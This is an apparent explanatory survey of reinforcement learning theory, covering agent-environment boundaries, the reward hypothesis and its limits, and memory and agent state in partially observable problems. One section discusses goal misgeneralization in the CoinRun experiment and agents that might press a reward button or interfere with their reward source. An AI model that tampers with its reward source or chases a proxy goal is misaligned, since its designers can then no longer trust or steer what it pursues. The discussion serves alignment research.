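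In the second description, the true value and the prediction are both 0.5, so the gap is zero and the guarantee is 0.5. In the first description, the true values are 1 and 0, so the prediction is off by 0.5 each time and ε_approx is 0.25. The guarantee becomes 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is useless because no reward in the problem is below 0. The policy earns 0.5 under both descriptions because it has only one available action.

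Jiang repairs the theorem by requiring less of the learner's predictions. The old assumption was that one of the available functions matches the true value in every situation. Jiang instead assumes, first, that some available function matches the reward on average under every mix of situations and actions that the learner's possible policies could produce. In the example, 0.5 meets this condition under both descriptions, and the guarantee is 0.5 under both. Second, any other function must do worse on the data by exactly its average squared distance from the good one.

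The second part is needed because matching on average isn't enough for the learner to find the right function. Suppose the reward is always 0.5, and the learner must choose between predicting 1 in A and 0 in B, or 0.6 in both. The first is right on average, but its squared error is 0.25, against 0.01 for the second, so the learner wrongly picks the second. Jiang proves the same kind of guarantee for fitted Q-iteration, a method that learns in several rounds from a fixed set of data and is a forerunner of the Atari programs.

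Jiang's repair gives up the usual value functions and the Bellman equation for single states, since averages don't describe any single state. It compares the learner's policy with the best that the learner's own set of functions supports, and a policy that distinguishes more situations might do better. The proofs are also harder. The advantage is that the new assumptions concern averages, which can be estimated from ordinary data, although checking them for every function and every mix would take a lot of computation. Jiang proves that no method can reliably check the old assumption from such data. Still, Jiang doesn't recommend dropping the older style of analysis, which is easier to work with.

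The expected return of a fixed policy from the usual starting point is the same wherever we draw the line between agent and environment. Anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the returns. The values of particular states do depend on where we draw the line, and so does whether a policy counts as optimal.

### An expert who knows the dice

Jiang also considers an extreme position for the line between agent and environment, "boundary 0". In a computer game, the apparently random events come from a formula that starts from a hidden number. If the state includes that number, nothing in the game is random. Any reinforcement learning problem can be rewritten this way, by making all the random draws before the start and adding them to the state.

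The optimal policy for the can-collecting robot depends on what the state includes. Suppose that whenever the battery was low, the state included whether searching at that step would drain it. The best policy would search when that was safe, which is six times in ten, and recharge otherwise. The value of a low battery would rise from 15.25 to 16.5. The office and the robot's body would be unchanged, but the ordinary robot can't follow this policy because it can't tell in advance whether a search will drain the battery.

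The ordinary robot would do worse by copying an expert that can see the hidden number. When the battery is low, the expert searches six times out of ten, and its choices look random to the robot. If the robot searched at random that often, its value on a high battery would be about 15.8, less than the 16.95 it would get by always recharging. Jiang constructs a case in which the expert's demonstrations are completely useless. The problem can arise in practice, because researchers have trained neural networks to imitate planning programs that copy a game's entire memory, including the hidden number.

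### Notebooks and sticks

In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) question whether there should be a clean line between agent and environment. They trace the line to the Markov property. If the state already contains everything relevant, the agent only has to choose well. But real agents often have to make the world usable first, by tidying a desk or writing something down. Expert Tetris players, for instance, rotate a falling piece on the screen instead of in their heads.

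The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the skull. In their example, Inga and Otto are both going to a museum. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers hold that if the notebook is always available, it does the same job for Otto as Inga's memory does for her.

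By the control rule, Otto's notebook has a better claim to be inside the agent than a brain does, because Otto can write any address in it and cross it out again, while Inga can't rewrite her memory at will. Otto's control isn't absolute either, since water could damage the notebook.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object to the extended mind on other grounds. They argue that being closely connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it, and that ink on paper is only "dead symbols". Later defenders stopped claiming that the notebook does the same thing as memory and argued instead that it complements memory. Tomczyk (2023) concludes in *The Locus of Agency in Extended Cognitive Systems* that accepting an extended mind doesn't commit anyone to an extended agent. Otto's belief about the museum's address might be partly in the notebook, while Otto alone decides to go there.

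Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that, besides reward, agents need a drive toward a good fit between agent and environment, which they call coherence. They argue that agents learn habits like note-taking poorly from reward, because writing a note earns no immediate reward. Going to the charger earns no immediate reward either, but Q-learning can still learn to do it. However, a charged battery shows up in the robot's next state, while the benefit of a note may not show up anywhere until the agent has learned to use it. That makes note-taking harder to learn, but it doesn't show that a separate drive is necessary, and Harutyunyan and colleagues grant that the resulting behavior may well maximize reward. They sketch a mathematical version of coherence that uses complex numbers and leave its full development to later work.

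The physicist Niels Bohr gave an example in which the boundary between a person and their surroundings moves while the objects stay the same. A person feels their way around a dark room with a stick. If they hold it loosely, they feel the stick as an object in their hand, but if they grip it firmly, they stop noticing it and feel the wall at its far end. A firm grip gives the hand control over the tip, so control and the felt boundary move outward together.

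*The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that what counts as an action or an observation can change during learning, as an agent's control and understanding grow. For example, a beginner driver has to think about the clutch, and finds out only after acting whether the car will move off smoothly. A year later, the driver just decides to pull out, and the car does. Pulling out smoothly used to be an outcome and is now an action, and the driver can plan a route in terms of such actions. In a rented car with a stiff clutch, the same driver has to pay attention to the pedals again.

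## Can every goal be written as a reward?

In the textbook, a reward crosses the line between agent and environment wherever that line is drawn. Without the reward, the interface would describe what an agent does but not what it is trying to do. A log might show the can-collecting robot returning to base every afternoon, but the robot's goal could be to keep its battery full or to avoid people, or it could have no goal at all. The reward is meant to specify the goal, and it can do so only if a designer can turn any goal into a reward.

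Sutton and Barto assume that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. They call this assumption the reward hypothesis. Littman suggested it, and Sutton put it on a web page in 2004.

The examples in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* make it look easy to write a goal as a reward. To teach a robot to walk, researchers have rewarded it at each time step in proportion to its forward motion. In a maze, the reward is often −1 per step, so a quicker escape gives a higher total. A chess program gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Sutton and Barto advise against also rewarding it for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that such extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged if each one equals the discounted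 rise in some score of the position. The program then loses the extra reward when its position gets worse.

### Goals as preferences

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. It treats a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Because chance affects what happens, the ranking also has to cover gambles, such as a 70% chance of one history and a 30% chance of another. The ranking is defined without reference to the environment, which only limits the histories an agent can bring about. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point in time onward, the gamble it produces always ranks at least as high.

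Their first four conditions, or axioms, come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on rational choice in the 1940s. Here they are for the owner of a self-driving taxi:

| Axiom | What it requires of the owner |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The owner can rank any two outcomes, or call them equally good. |
| Transitivity | If arriving on time beats arriving late, and arriving late beats a crash, then arriving on time beats a crash. |
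| Independence | If arriving on time beats arriving late, then a coin flip between arriving on time and a breakdown beats a coin flip between arriving late and a breakdown. |
| Continuity | At some probability of a crash, a gamble between arriving on time and crashing is exactly as good as certainly arriving late. |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anybody whose preferences meet these four conditions ranks gambles by the expected value of a number u, called utility. Here u scores whole histories. A designer could turn u into a reward by rewarding the agent after every step with the change in u. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, which may be more than the agent or the designer can remember. The rewards in the textbook are Markov, meaning that they depend only on the latest step.

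A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t for a single transition (one observation and the action taken on it) and t·A for the gamble A with t placed in front of every history in it. For each t there has to be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all gambles A and B,

p (t·A) + (1 − p) B ∼ p (t·B) + (1 − p) A

Here p is the probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and ∼ means "equally good". In terms of utility, the formula becomes u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)], so putting t first multiplies the difference in utility between any two histories by the same factor. When γ(t) is 1, an agent facing two equally likely histories doesn't care which one t delays.

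Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a reward r and a discount γ with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where the empty history has utility 0. Half of the proof is short. Take A to be the history h and B to be the empty history. The formula for differences then gives u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t) u(h), and u(t) can serve as the reward r(t). The equation has the same form as the return in the first section.

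In the first section a person had to choose the robot's discount factor, but here it follows from the preferences. Putting t in place of h gives γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1, so a designer who values one can at 1 and two cans in a row at 1.9 is implicitly using a discount factor of 0.9. The factor can also differ between transitions. For example, it could be 1 for every move of a chess game except the last, where it is 0.

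### Exactly one coffee

Suppose somebody wants exactly one coffee. No coffee is worth 0 and one coffee is worth 1, but two are worth 0 because the second ruins the person's sleep. Write c for drinking a coffee. The equation gives u(c) = r(c), so r(c) is 1. For two coffees it gives

u(c·c) = r(c) + γ(c) u(c) = 1 + γ(c)

This has to equal 0, so γ(c) would have to be −1, which is outside the permitted range. A negative discount would mean that drinking a coffee reverses the person's later preferences. That does happen here, because the person prefers a coffee to none but, after drinking one, prefers not to have another. Bowling and colleagues prove that even if the discount could be any nonnegative number, a Markov reward would still require the ranking of what comes next to be the same regardless of what came before.

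The equation fails because drinking a coffee is the same transition both times. If the observation includes whether the person has already had a coffee, the first can have a reward of 1 and any later one a reward of −1. With γ = 1, the totals for zero, one and two coffees are 0, 1 and 0, as required. A third coffee would bring the total to −1, so if three coffees are no worse than two, the observation must also include whether the person has already had two.

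The same fix works for any goal that depends on a limited record of the past. In the extreme case, the observation could include everything that has happened. Then no transition repeats, and any goal that meets the first four axioms can be written as a reward. Whether a goal has a Markov reward therefore depends partly on what the interface's designer included in the observations.

### Whose goal is it?

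Bowling and colleagues distinguish two readings of the word "received" in the hypothesis. With subjective goals, the preferences belong to the agent, which can work out the reward from its own observations. With objective goals, the preferences belong to a designer, who watches the agent, sends it the reward, and may observe more than it does. If the coffee drinker is a robot that can't remember its last cup, a designer who kept count could still send it 1 and then −1. The robot would then receive different rewards for the same action in what looked to it like the same situation.

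The theorem holds for both readings, with the designer's observations replacing the agent's in the objective case. Bowling and colleagues have the designer apply the discount, which keeps the standard interface. If γ is 0.9 and the robot finds two cans on every step, it receives rewards of 2, then 1.8, then 1.62, and adds them up without further discounting.

The textbook puts the computation of reward outside the agent, so the agent's goals are objective in this sense, whereas Murphy's agent computes its own reward and so has subjective goals. The difference matters when the designer specifies the wrong preferences, because an agent may then perfectly maximize an objective reward and still fail its designer.

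### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer who uses a reward to convey a task to a learning agent. The task can be a ranking of histories of a fixed length, but it can also be a set of acceptable policies or a ranking of policies. For each kind, Abel and colleagues prove that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

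Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two rooms, pressing a red or a blue button in each room before moving to the other. Alice will accept either policy that uses red in one room and blue in the other, but not the policies that use one color in both. Each of the four buttons adds a fixed amount to the return. The two acceptable policies together press each button once, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the two pairs have the same combined value. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both beat both of the others. In the same way, no Markov reward can express the task of picking any direction on a grid and always moving that way.

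Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the fifth axiom. The value of pressing red in the second room depends on what the robot pressed in the first, just as the value of a coffee depends on whether it is the second. If the state includes the last button pressed, a reward for pressing a different color solves the problem. In another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, Alice prefers one policy to another that differs only in a state the robot never reaches. Bowling and colleagues don't count that as a goal, because the two policies produce identical histories.

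Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these environments, no reward could express some of the sets. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. Abel and colleagues also found a fast method, based on linear programming, that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a complete description of the environment.

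Alice's knowledge of the environment matters because, as Abel and colleagues prove, a task can have a reward in each of several environments without having any single reward that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start". The agent must be able to go back, but it doesn't have to do so. In a building with a known floor plan, a designer can list the rooms with no way back and penalize entering them. In a new building the list is wrong, and making a new one requires knowledge that the agent is supposed to learn for itself.

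If a task is to follow one fixed policy that always chooses the same action in a given state, a reward can always express it by giving 1 when the agent takes the policy's action and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate consider this version of the question trivial. Such a reward also reduces the agent's job to copying. A chess program trained with it would only repeat moves that its designer had already worked out, but the appeal of rewards is that they let a designer describe winning without knowing how to win.

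### Values that don't compare

Completeness requires that, for every pair of outcomes, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who can't compare the two does neither. Abel and colleagues, in *Three Dogmas*, cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that may have no common measure, such as justice and happiness, and ask how anybody would rank a walk on the beach against breakfast. Suppose a person can't say which of these is better. If the person were indifferent, adding a free pastry to the breakfast would make it the preferred option. Many people would still be unable to say which is better, so they were not indifferent.

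An agent has to choose the walk or the breakfast eventually, but if it chooses by tossing a coin, that doesn't show the two were equal. A reward function has to give each a number, and if the numbers are equal, any small bonus decides between them. Chang observes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, although it can be longer or heavier. A designer who knows what the comparison is for can often say in what respect to compare the options. When nobody can, the reward function still ranks them or treats them as equal, even though nobody has judged them that way.

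### Risk

The economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 how people's choices can violate independence. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first case and the 10% chance in the second. But the second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both. By independence, this removal can't change which option is better, so no utility function, and therefore no reward, produces both choices.

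In response to evidence of human irrationality in general, Bowling and colleagues distinguish people's behavior from their goals. On this view, the people in Allais's example are making a mistake. Other defenders of expected utility reply that the outcomes differ. They argue that getting nothing after turning down a certain million feels worse than getting nothing when that was likely anyway, and a history can record what the agent turned down. This rescues independence, but someone who can always redescribe the outcomes can make almost any choice consistent with the axiom.

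More ordinary caution causes a milder problem. Skalse and Abate consider an agent that prefers a reliable 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists would model this preference by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can have returns that match the transformed totals for every possible history. Any Markov reward whose returns rank all histories in the same order as the original has the same returns, up to a change of scale and an added constant. With square roots, for example, a robot's first can is worth 1 and its second only about 0.41. The reward for a can then depends on how many the robot already has, as in the coffee problem, and adding the running total to the state solves this.

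Some cautious goals can't be written as a reward even if the agent has a perfect memory. Suppose a designer scores a policy by its average return minus three times the variance, a measure of how widely the returns spread. A certain return of 1 scores 1 and a certain 0 scores 0, but a coin flip between them has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores −0.25 and ranks below the certain 0. This violates independence, and extra memory can't help because the problem is how the score ranks the gamble itself. The ranking is also odd, since the coin flip never turns out worse than the certain 0.

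Bowling and colleagues discuss a goal with a variance penalty that a reward can partly capture if the agent has memory. The agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. A policy's score is its expected total minus three times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, while choosing the opposite of the first payment always totals 1, so it scores 1. If the state includes the first payment, a reward can lead the agent to this best policy, but it still can't reproduce the designer's ranking of all the others.

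### Several goals at once

Our taxi's owner wants it to be safe, punctual and economical. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that agents in situations like this need a separate reward for each goal. Rewards are usually combined by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results, which can miss good compromises. Suppose one way of driving scores 10 for safety and 0 for punctuality, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. An owner who cares about the lower of the two scores wants the third. With equal weights of 1 the totals are 10, 10 and 8, and with any other weights one of the extremes still has the highest total. Choosing between the extremes by a daily coin toss would average 5 for each goal, but the taxi would still score 0 for one of them every day.

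Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward ranks all policies the same way as some combination of several goals, then a weighted sum of the goals' separate rewards gives the same ranking. A single Markov reward therefore cannot express maximizing the lowest score among the goals, putting one goal strictly ahead of another, or maximizing one goal subject to a minimum on another, except in special cases where the extra goals make no difference.

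Bowling and colleagues reply that such goals break the axioms, and that the violations are more serious than they look. Suppose a taxi owner wants as many fares as possible, provided that safety averages at least 0. A fast trip earns 1 fare and −1 for safety, and a slow trip earns no fare and +1 for safety. Driving fast on half the trips averages 0 for safety, which is acceptable, but always driving fast averages −1, which is not. If a coin flip now makes half of all trips slow, whatever the taxi does, then driving fast on all the remaining trips averages 0 for safety and earns more than driving fast on half of them, so it becomes the better plan.

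So once the coin has left the decision to the taxi, driving fast is right only because the coin might have landed the other way. Without the coin, the same taxi on the same road should drive fast only half the time. Bowling and colleagues find it hard to accept that what an agent should do now depends on events that could have happened and didn't. This differs from the case of a fleet owner who wants one taxi's speed to depend on how the others are driving, because the other trips actually happen and a state can record how many there were of each kind.

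Putting safety strictly first breaks continuity instead, because no gain in punctuality would make up for any increase in the chance of a crash. An owner who took this goal literally would never let the taxi leave the depot. Rules like this are probably better understood as very large weights, which a single reward can represent.

Vamplew and colleagues also make an argument about learning that these replies don't answer. If the can-collecting robot's owner raised the penalty for a rescue from 3 to 10, a robot that had kept separate records of cans and rescues could work out a new policy almost immediately, while one that had stored only total reward would have to learn again. This is a good reason to give agents more than one signal, even when a single reward could express the goal at any one time.

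### "Reward is enough"

People often confuse the reward hypothesis with a stronger claim. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities, including perception, language, social intelligence and imitation, as means of maximizing reward. Researchers have usually given each ability its own goal, such as labeling objects for perception. *Reward is enough* suggests that one general goal would produce them all. For example, a squirrel that maximizes food needs perception, memory and the ability to deal with other squirrels.

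The reward hypothesis is about what a goal is, while the later claim in *Reward is enough* is about where abilities come from. Every goal might be expressible as a reward even if agents that pursue rewards never become very intelligent, and rewards might be enough to produce intelligence even if some goals can't be written as rewards. Sutton, who cowrote *Reward is enough*, connected the two claims in an October 2021 discussion published by AIhub by defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, an idea that goes back to the AI pioneer John McCarthy. If all goals can be written as rewards and intelligence is the computational part of achieving them, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

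This leaves largely open which rewards and environments would do it. The can-collecting robot reaches its best possible policy with two simple rules, and more reward maximization won't make it more intelligent. The claim depends heavily on the environment, which must be rich enough for sophisticated abilities to increase reward.

Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward could lead to learning and imitation, but doubt that it could account for the full range of human language or social life. They point out that animals have many drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, which operate on different time scales. They also describe evolution as having a single objective, reproductive fitness. That weakens their case somewhat, because a single objective may then be enough at the level of evolution, even though the animals it produced have many drives.

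### Does a trained agent want its reward?

Whether a designer can express a goal as a reward is a separate question from whether an agent trained on that reward ends up with the goal. Everyday language makes the two easy to confuse, because a reward sounds like something the agent wants. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports on a 2023 discussion in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas separated reward from pleasure. An athlete, for instance, puts up with painful training for a later achievement. But the reward in that example is still something the athlete cares about.

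Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2022 essay called *Reward is not the optimization target* that this is the wrong way to think about many trained agents. The argument starts from what the reward does during training. In a common family of methods, policy gradients, the agent has a preference score for each action and chooses high-scoring actions more often. After it takes action a in state s and the return G follows, the training program adjusts the score:

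score(a) ← score(a) + α G (1 − π(a | s))

Suppose the can-collecting robot has a low battery and is equally likely to recharge or search. It recharges, the return is 2, and α is 0.1. The score for recharging rises by 0.1, and a matching rule lowers the score for searching by 0.1. The robot is now about 55% likely to recharge. The return is used only in the update, and the robot's policy does not need to receive it, as in the second style of agent that Gym allows.

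On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever led to the actions that came before it, so what a trained agent pursues depends on what it did in training. If a button in the office gave the robot a reward of 100, but the robot never pressed it during training, no update would have made pressing it more likely, and the trained robot might roll past it to pick up a can. A robot whose goal was reward, and that knew about the button, would press it.

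An experiment from the same year shows that a trained agent's apparent goal can differ from its reward. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game, CoinRun, in which the only reward came from reaching a coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, though it could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies. In training, getting the coin and reaching the end always happened together, so an agent pursuing either goal would have earned the same reward.

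One defense of the textbook's language is that it describes a division of labor. The designer chooses a reward that would bring about good behavior if maximized, and the researcher builds a learning algorithm to try to maximize it. On this reading, "the agent's goal is to maximize reward" describes what the algorithm is for and is not a claim about the finished policy.

Another reply relies on Watkins and Dayan's theorem, described above. If Q-learning keeps trying every action in every state, it will eventually press the button, and its estimates will then favor pressing. Turner answers that real training never tries every action in every state. That seems right for an agent in a large world, though it makes the conclusion depend on how thoroughly the agent explores.

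The type of agent also matters. Some agents learn a model that predicts reward, then search for the actions with the highest predicted reward. DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, works roughly this way. Such an agent optimizes predicted reward even when evaluating actions it has never taken. If its model correctly predicted the reward for pressing the button, the agent would press it. A later section discusses whether such an agent would also interfere with the source of its reward.

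Silver and Sutton predicted that powerful AI would learn mainly from its own experience, and sketched how to make it follow people's commands or care about their welfare. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that such agents may well have more in common with MuZero than with language models, but strongly disagrees that the safety problem is close to solved. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes asks what kind of reward function would lead a very capable agent to care about people for their own sake, and acknowledges that there may not be one.

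## What must an agent keep of its past?

An agent has to choose its actions based on what it knows. In the textbook's loop this takes no memory, because the agent receives the environment's full state at every step. The can-collecting robot, for example, always receives its correct battery level, "high" or "low".

MDPs assume an agent with what Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) call "complete and perfect perceptual abilities," which few real agents have. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* describes a robot that has to find its way around a large office building. Sometimes a corridor looks like a corner to its sensors, and sometimes it overshoots when it tries to turn. Even with a perfect map, it can't tell two similar corridors apart by looking at them. If it chose its actions from its latest observation alone, it would do the same thing in every place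 that looks the same, so it has to remember something about how it got there.

### A tiger behind one of two doors

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent can't see the state. Instead, it receives an observation whose probability depends on the action it took and the state it reached. Åström studied this as a control problem in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), and Kaelbling and colleagues later brought methods for solving it from operations research into AI.

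In their best-known example, an agent stands in front of two closed doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives a reward of 10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1, and it then hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the game starts again, with the tiger equally likely to be behind either door.

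The agent can't observe the state, but it can keep a belief state, which is a probability for each state the environment might be in. Here one number is enough, the probability b that the tiger is on the left. When the agent hears the tiger on the left, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′ = 0.85 b / [0.85 b + 0.15 (1 − b)]

In general, the update must also account for changes in the state between observations, but in this example the tiger does not move while the agent listens.

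| Sounds so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, left | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| left, right | 0.5 | −45 |

One sound isn't enough to justify opening a door, because a 15% chance of losing 100 outweighs an 85% chance of winning 10. After two matching sounds, opening a door is worth the risk, while two sounds that disagree cancel out. The best policy over a long run is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. The model has no special category for actions that gather information. Listening is worthwhile because a better belief leads to a better choice of door.

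Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief after each observation, and a policy, which picks an action from the belief. The belief captures everything in the history that helps predict what comes next, so remembering more can't raise the expected reward. Treating beliefs as states turns the POMDP into an MDP.

The agent often doesn't need to keep its whole belief. In the tiger problem it only needs a counter that goes up for each sound on the left, down for each sound on the right, and back to zero when it opens a door. If it hears correctly only 65% of the time, it needs to count higher in each direction, because it should wait until one side is five sounds ahead before opening a door. Kaelbling and colleagues know of no general way to predict from a problem's size how much memory the best policy will need.

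Beliefs have two drawbacks. The first is that planning with them takes a lot of calculation. A plan for t steps of the tiger problem has to name one of three actions for every series of sounds the agent might hear, so there are 3 possible plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and over 14 million for four. Good algorithms discard most of these, but exact methods still can't solve large problems. The second drawback, which matters more for learning, is that an agent can't compute its belief unless it knows how reliable its hearing is, because the update formula contains the numbers 0.85 and 0.15.

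### Histories instead of states

It is also possible to describe an environment without any hidden state. Abel and colleagues do this in their 2023 definition of continual learning. They start from an interface (A, O), where A is a set of at least two actions and O is a set of observations. A history is any finite sequence of actions and observations, and H is the set of all histories. An environment and an agent are then two functions:

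e: H × A → Δ(O)

λ: H → Δ(A)

Δ(O) is the set of probability distributions over O. The environment takes the history and the agent's latest action, and returns a probability for each observation. The agent takes the history and returns a probability for each action.

In this form, the environment of the tiger problem contains no tiger, only a long list of probabilities. If the agent listens at the start, it hears a sound on the left with probability 0.5. After one sound on the left, the probability that the next is also on the left is 0.745, and after two it is about 0.83. If the agent then opens the right-hand door, it finds the prize with probability 0.97. No agent could distinguish this environment from one with a real tiger through the interface.

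The advantage of this form is its generality. It covers every MDP and every POMDP, as well as environments that nobody knows how to describe in terms of states. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, give the example of an agent that uses the World Wide Web through a computer terminal. Its actions are keystrokes and mouse movements, its observations are the pixels on the screen, and a designer can write down both sets without knowing how many states the Web has. The form also allows a single stream of experience that never ends, so the environment doesn't have to restart from time to time as a video game does.

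No history in such a stream ever repeats, because each is one step longer than the last. The Bellman equation still holds with histories in place of states, as Dong and colleagues note, but a learner can't do much with it. Watkins and Dayan's guarantee for Q-learning depends on returning to the same states, and an agent on a single stream meets each history once. Even the tiger problem, with only three actions and two sounds, has about 60 million possible histories of ten steps. An agent that stored its whole history would also need memory that grows without limit.

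### Agent state

To learn anything, then, an agent has to treat different histories as if they were the same. It does so by keeping a summary of bounded size, the agent state, and updating it at every step:

X′ = f(X, A, O′, U)

Here X is the old agent state, A is the action the agent just took, O′ is the observation that followed, and U is a random number, for agents that make some of their choices by chance. The agent state update function is f. The agent chooses its actions from X alone, so anything that f drops can't affect its later choices.

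Lu and colleagues divide the agent state into three parts, using DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen, as an example. The situational state describes the agent's present circumstances. In DQN it is the last few frames of the game, because a single frame of tennis, for example, doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The epistemic state is what the agent has learned about the environment, which for DQN means the weights of its neural network and a store of recent experience. The algorithmic state is information the agent keeps that isn't about the environment, such as which network it is currently following in a version of DQN that trains several. In a language model, the context window (the text it can take in at once) can serve as agent state.

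Dong and colleagues use the same division but call the situational part the aleatoric state. They built a very simple agent of this kind to find out what they could prove about it. One of their tests is a service station that holds one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Slow service is free but has only a 50% chance of finishing at each step. Fast service costs 50 cents and always finishes in one step. The agent doesn't know that customers arrive less often if any of the last dozen had a long wait.

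The agent's aleatoric state is a single bit indicating whether a customer is present. Its epistemic state holds four value estimates, one for each combination of situation and service speed, and four counts of how often it has tried each. Its algorithmic state is a clock. These ten numbers don't include the station's reputation. Even so, in 200 simulations the agent's average reward rose well above what slow service earns, toward the maximum of 50 cents a step earned by always serving fast. Two simpler agents, which began with slow service and looked for evidence that speeding up would increase their reward, never changed. A little fast service doesn't help, because one slowly served customer in the last dozen is enough to keep others away.

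Dong and colleagues' agent succeeds because it is optimistic. Its estimates start high, and it adds a bonus to any action it has rarely tried, so it keeps trying fast service long enough to find out what happens. It also raises its discount factor over time, which lets it consider slower consequences as it gains experience.

The main result is a bound on regret, the total reward that the agent loses over T steps compared with the best possible policy. In the simplest case, where the aleatoric state is good enough to predict the value of every action, the regret is at most about

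(√(SA) + τ) T^(4/5) + SA T^(1/5) + τ⁵

leaving out constants and logarithms. S is the number of aleatoric states, A is the number of actions, and τ is roughly the time it takes for the average reward of the best policy that uses only those states to settle down. The number of states in the environment doesn't appear, so the same bound applies to a service station and to the Web. Learning can still be slow. The regret per step shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as much experience.

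In most environments a small summary loses something that matters. Dong and colleagues measure this loss by distortion, the largest gap, over all aleatoric states and actions, between the best achievable values of an action after different histories that the agent lumps into the same state. In the long run the agent loses at most four times the distortion per step, and in some environments every policy that uses only the aleatoric state loses at least the distortion.

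This guarantee can be much too pessimistic. In the tiger problem, the best policy needs no memory beyond a counter that stops at two in either direction. But suppose the agent heard 100 sounds on the left and then three on the right. The counter would go from 2 to −1, which normally means that the tiger is probably on the right, although it is almost certainly on the left. An agent that follows the best policy would have opened a door long before this, but the distortion covers every possible history, including this one. It is therefore as large as it can be, which makes the bound useless.

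### Choosing what to forget

Dong and colleagues' agent can't change how it summarizes its past, because the designer fixes the update function in advance. *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (Hutter, 2008) proposes a way for an agent to use its experience to choose a summary. A candidate summary is a map Φ that turns each history into a state. The agent uses Φ to rewrite its past as a sequence of states, actions and rewards, then calculates how many bits it would take to write down the states (given the actions) and the rewards (given the states). The best Φ has the smallest total. If Φ keeps too little, the rewards look random and take many bits to record. The same happens to the states if Φ keeps too much. If it keeps the whole history, no state ever repeats and the method fails.

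In Hutter's small example, each observation is the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and the reward is twice the previous observation plus the present one. The right summary is therefore the last two observations. Hutter's formulas give these totals for 1,000 steps:

| Observations the agent keeps | Bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 1,279 |

Keeping one observation is slightly worse than keeping none, because it makes the rewards easier to predict but recording the states cancels that gain. An agent that improved its summary in small steps could therefore get stuck keeping no observations. Hutter gives a precise standard for a good summary, but finding one still requires searching a huge number of possible maps from histories to states.

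Predictive state representations, which Littman, Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed in 2001, define the agent's state as predictions about what it would observe if it took certain actions, without using hidden states. The tiger problem needs only one prediction, the probability q of hearing the tiger on the left at the next listen. It contains the same information as the belief b, since q = 0.15 + 0.7b. But the agent can test q by listening, whereas it would have to open a door to test b. Hutter remarked in 2008 that these representations still lacked proper learning algorithms.

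Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give two conditions that together ensure a summary of the history loses nothing. The agent state must predict both the next reward and the next agent state as well as the whole history does. A belief state meets both conditions. The last few frames of a video game usually don't, and some familiar results about MDPs then no longer apply.

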